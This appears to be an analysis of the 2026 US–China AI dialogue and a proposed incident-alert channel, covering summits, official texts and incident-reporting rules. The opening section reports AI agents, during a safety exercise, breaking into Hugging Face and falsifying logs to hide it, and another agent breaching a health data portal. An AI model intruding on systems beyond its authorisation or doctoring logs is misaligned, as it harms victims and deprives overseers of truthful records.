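Bessent had expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They started after about eighteen.

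### The incidents of the summer

Meanwhile, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into real computer systems. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cited this case and an Australian statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

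These incidents may explain why the subject changed, but not why Trump and Xi agreed to talk, because that agreement came two months earlier. In May Bessent spoke of keeping models away from criminals, whereas by September his main proposal was a way for the two governments to warn each other when something went wrong. The models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company that was testing them, so stopping the spread of models would not have prevented the attack.

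Asia Times (2026) notes that Reuters first reported the planned AI talks on 21 July, and says they would likely cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up 28 partner countries at its Shanghai conference that month.

### Talks inside the trade talks

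The first exchange took place in the United States on the weekend of 19–20 September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade, led the two sides. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in this round as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

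On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This wording places the AI talks among the trade talks rather than treating them as a continuation of the Geneva talks. Bessent and He met often, could reach their presidents quickly and had already negotiated a truce.

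Placing AI inside the trade talks also made it easier to link the two issues. If the two sides quarrelled over tariffs, the same officials would have to decide whether to keep meeting about AI. Tariff negotiators have little expertise in computer security, so they would need specialists to discuss anything beyond general principles.

### The two governments' texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China followed with a list of eight points. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording on AI, and Xinhua published the Chinese wording.

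| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | To be set up for "SI incidents" | To be set up for "AI incidents" |
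| What to call the technology | The presidents agreed on "super intelligence" | Not among the eight points |

The two texts are much more alike than those published after Bali or Woodside, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. They differ mainly in the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using its own. The two names probably cover the same subject, but an official who wanted to avoid discussing an incident could argue that an ordinary chatbot was not "super".

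The word "benefits" appears in both texts, whereas the White House had mentioned only risk and safety at Woodside. A Chinese delegation can now raise access to chips, as it did in Geneva, and stay within the agreed subject. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI on 28 September, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The word also suited Trump, who has often dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

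"By November" and "in November" are compatible, but only the Chinese text clearly requires a meeting that month. In both texts, the channel has yet to be set up. Neither defines an incident, names the officials who would respond, or mentions export controls or human control of AI.

In the talks, Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", as Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported. He also wanted them to work together to prevent misuse. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS News that working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

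### From New York to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings. He said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would go well beyond the September texts, and would be more useful than a telephone line but also more sensitive.

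Six days later Washington tightened its chip controls again, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The next day in Washington, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that he gave no details of their contents or when officials would negotiate them. This was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. It was consistent with his speech in Shenzhen against global rules, because only two governments would set the guardrails.

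Beijing's account does not mention "guardrails". According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Chinese officials may still dislike the word, as Qin Gang did in 2023, or the presidents may have agreed on less than Trump suggested. Beijing has also not confirmed their reported understanding on military decisions.

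### Whether the November round took place

The talks were still to come on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced a separate AI meeting by early December. It may have happened in private, or both governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen, which Bessent attended, as the meeting. In September, Yonhap had predicted in The Korea Times that "the next exchange" would be the November summit.

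If so, the presidents technically kept the September agreement, but a conversation between two leaders cannot settle practical details such as who would answer a call at night. Other September promises have moved faster. The new trade council's agriculture group first met in late November for two days of talks in Beijing, which the Chinese ministry announced, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* (2026). Farm trade is easier because officials already know which goods are in dispute.

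There is also no sign that the incident channel is working. The presidents could announce its details in Miami, however, at what The Korea Times called a record fourth meeting in a year.

### What the channel needs

Paul Triolo, now a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such reports, a government may not know there is anything to warn the other about. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August, dated the attack to 11 to 13 July, but the company did not conclude that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week.

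The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to report safety incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the reports go to the state government. China is formally better placed, because since November 2025 most network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. But that duty falls on the operator of the affected network, and a warning to Washington would depend on the company whose model caused the damage.

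A simple calculation shows why early reports matter so much. Suppose software from the United States disables a Chinese hospital, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If it was an accident, Washington would have warned Beijing beforehand half the time, since it might not have known. If it was an attack, Washington would have sent such a warning one time in ten, because a warning would help the hospital defend itself. The chance of an attack, given a warning, is

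0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/6.

Without a warning, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack rises to about 64 per cent. An explanation afterwards barely lowers it, because a guilty government would also usually call the event an accident. If an innocent government would do so nine times in ten and a guilty one eight times in ten, the estimate falls only to about 62 per cent. China's explanation of the balloon in 2023 persuaded few people in Washington for much the same reason.

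The numbers are invented, but the example points to a danger in having a channel. Once Beijing expects warnings, it will be more suspicious of an incident that comes without one. If American companies reported so reliably that Washington could warn of nine accidents in ten, an accident without a warning would look 90 per cent likely to be an attack. Both governments would need to admit in advance that they will miss some accidents.

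The two sides also need a threshold for alerts, but it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. That might produce more alerts than anyone could read. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would produce fewer alerts, but some would come too late.

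The American proposal, as Stan describes it, covers incidents that threaten national security. If each country had to consider only its own security, the United States would not have to report an American AI agent that had escaped into a Chinese hospital, because the agent would not threaten the United States. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which Moscow did not publicly acknowledge until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, governments agreed in a convention to notify others of accidents whose effects could cross their borders. A similar rule for AI would require each country to consider whether an incident might harm the other.

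The AI channel also needs someone to answer it, since nobody answered the defence hotline in 2009. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notifications around the clock, mostly about routine matters such as missile launches. Routine traffic shows that the line works and helps staff recognise an unusual message. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, want Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before a crisis. Triolo wanted technical staff to handle the AI channel, perhaps from the two countries' existing AI safety institutions, though Beijing may distrust the American one because it also assesses Chinese models.

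A warning can also reveal secrets. If American officials explain how an agent got into a Chinese network, Chinese hackers may learn of a flaw that American networks share. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and some American researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use those reports. Chinese officials also have reason to be suspicious. In 2017 criminals and foreign governments used a hacking tool leaked from America's National Security Agency to attack computers around the world, including many in China.

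The first message could avoid most of this by giving only the affected system, the time the trouble began and a contact who can help stop it. Details of the method could wait until engineers had repaired the flaw. Companies would still worry about lawsuits and competitors, so governments would have to decide who may see a report. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

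### What specialists expect

The specialists VOA interviewed expected little at first. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be built on. She distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wanted the two presidents to hear quickly about anything that affected nuclear command.

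Her distinction shows that the channel would help least with attacks a government has ordered, because that government has no reason to call. A government that has lost control of a system has some reason to. Attacks by criminals fall in between, since the country they operate from may have tolerated them. According to The Straits Times, Bessent accused "dangerous" Chinese models of playing a part in cyberattacks after Shenzhen, so American officials may be tempted to use the channel for accusations.

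Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He said neither side had much reason to accept limits, because the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Kratsios's warning and Cai's conditions support his view, but they do not rule out a warning system, which would not limit either country's research.

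### Why the talks resumed

Fear best explains the timing. The Trump administration agreed to talk only after the alarm over Mythos, and it proposed the alert system after the summer's incidents. In Geneva the Americans had been much more worried than the Chinese, but by 2026 both sides could recognise the danger of flaws in their own banks and telephone networks.

The trade truce helped the two sides act on that fear by giving the presidents a reason to meet repeatedly and officials a chance to put AI on the agenda. Wang Yi said in May that the relationship was "anchored by presidential engagement", and counted two meetings and five phone calls since Trump's return, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interprets Xi's aim at the May summit as extending the truce and buying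 time. An AI dialogue required little of him and made the summits look productive. But the truce was already six months old when they agreed to talk, so it is unlikely to have been the only cause.

Bessent attributed the talks to America's lead in AI. This explanation is the weakest as a motive, since the United States was also ahead in 2025, when his administration had no interest in talking. It better explains how officials could defend the talks at home. Mythos made this easier because it alarmed Washington but also reassured it that an American company was ahead. The lead does not explain why Beijing agreed. Chinese commentators told their readers that Washington wanted to talk because it was falling behind, so each government could present the talks as a sign of its own strength.

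If fear is the better explanation, the dialogue should survive a trade quarrel and become more serious after another incident. If the truce is the better explanation, the dialogue could lapse with it in January. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Beijing badly needed to stop a spiral of new American export controls, and should hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. If Beijing carries out its threatened countermeasures to the November chip rule, Bessent and He will have to negotiate over minerals and chips while their staff try to agree on what counts as an AI incident.
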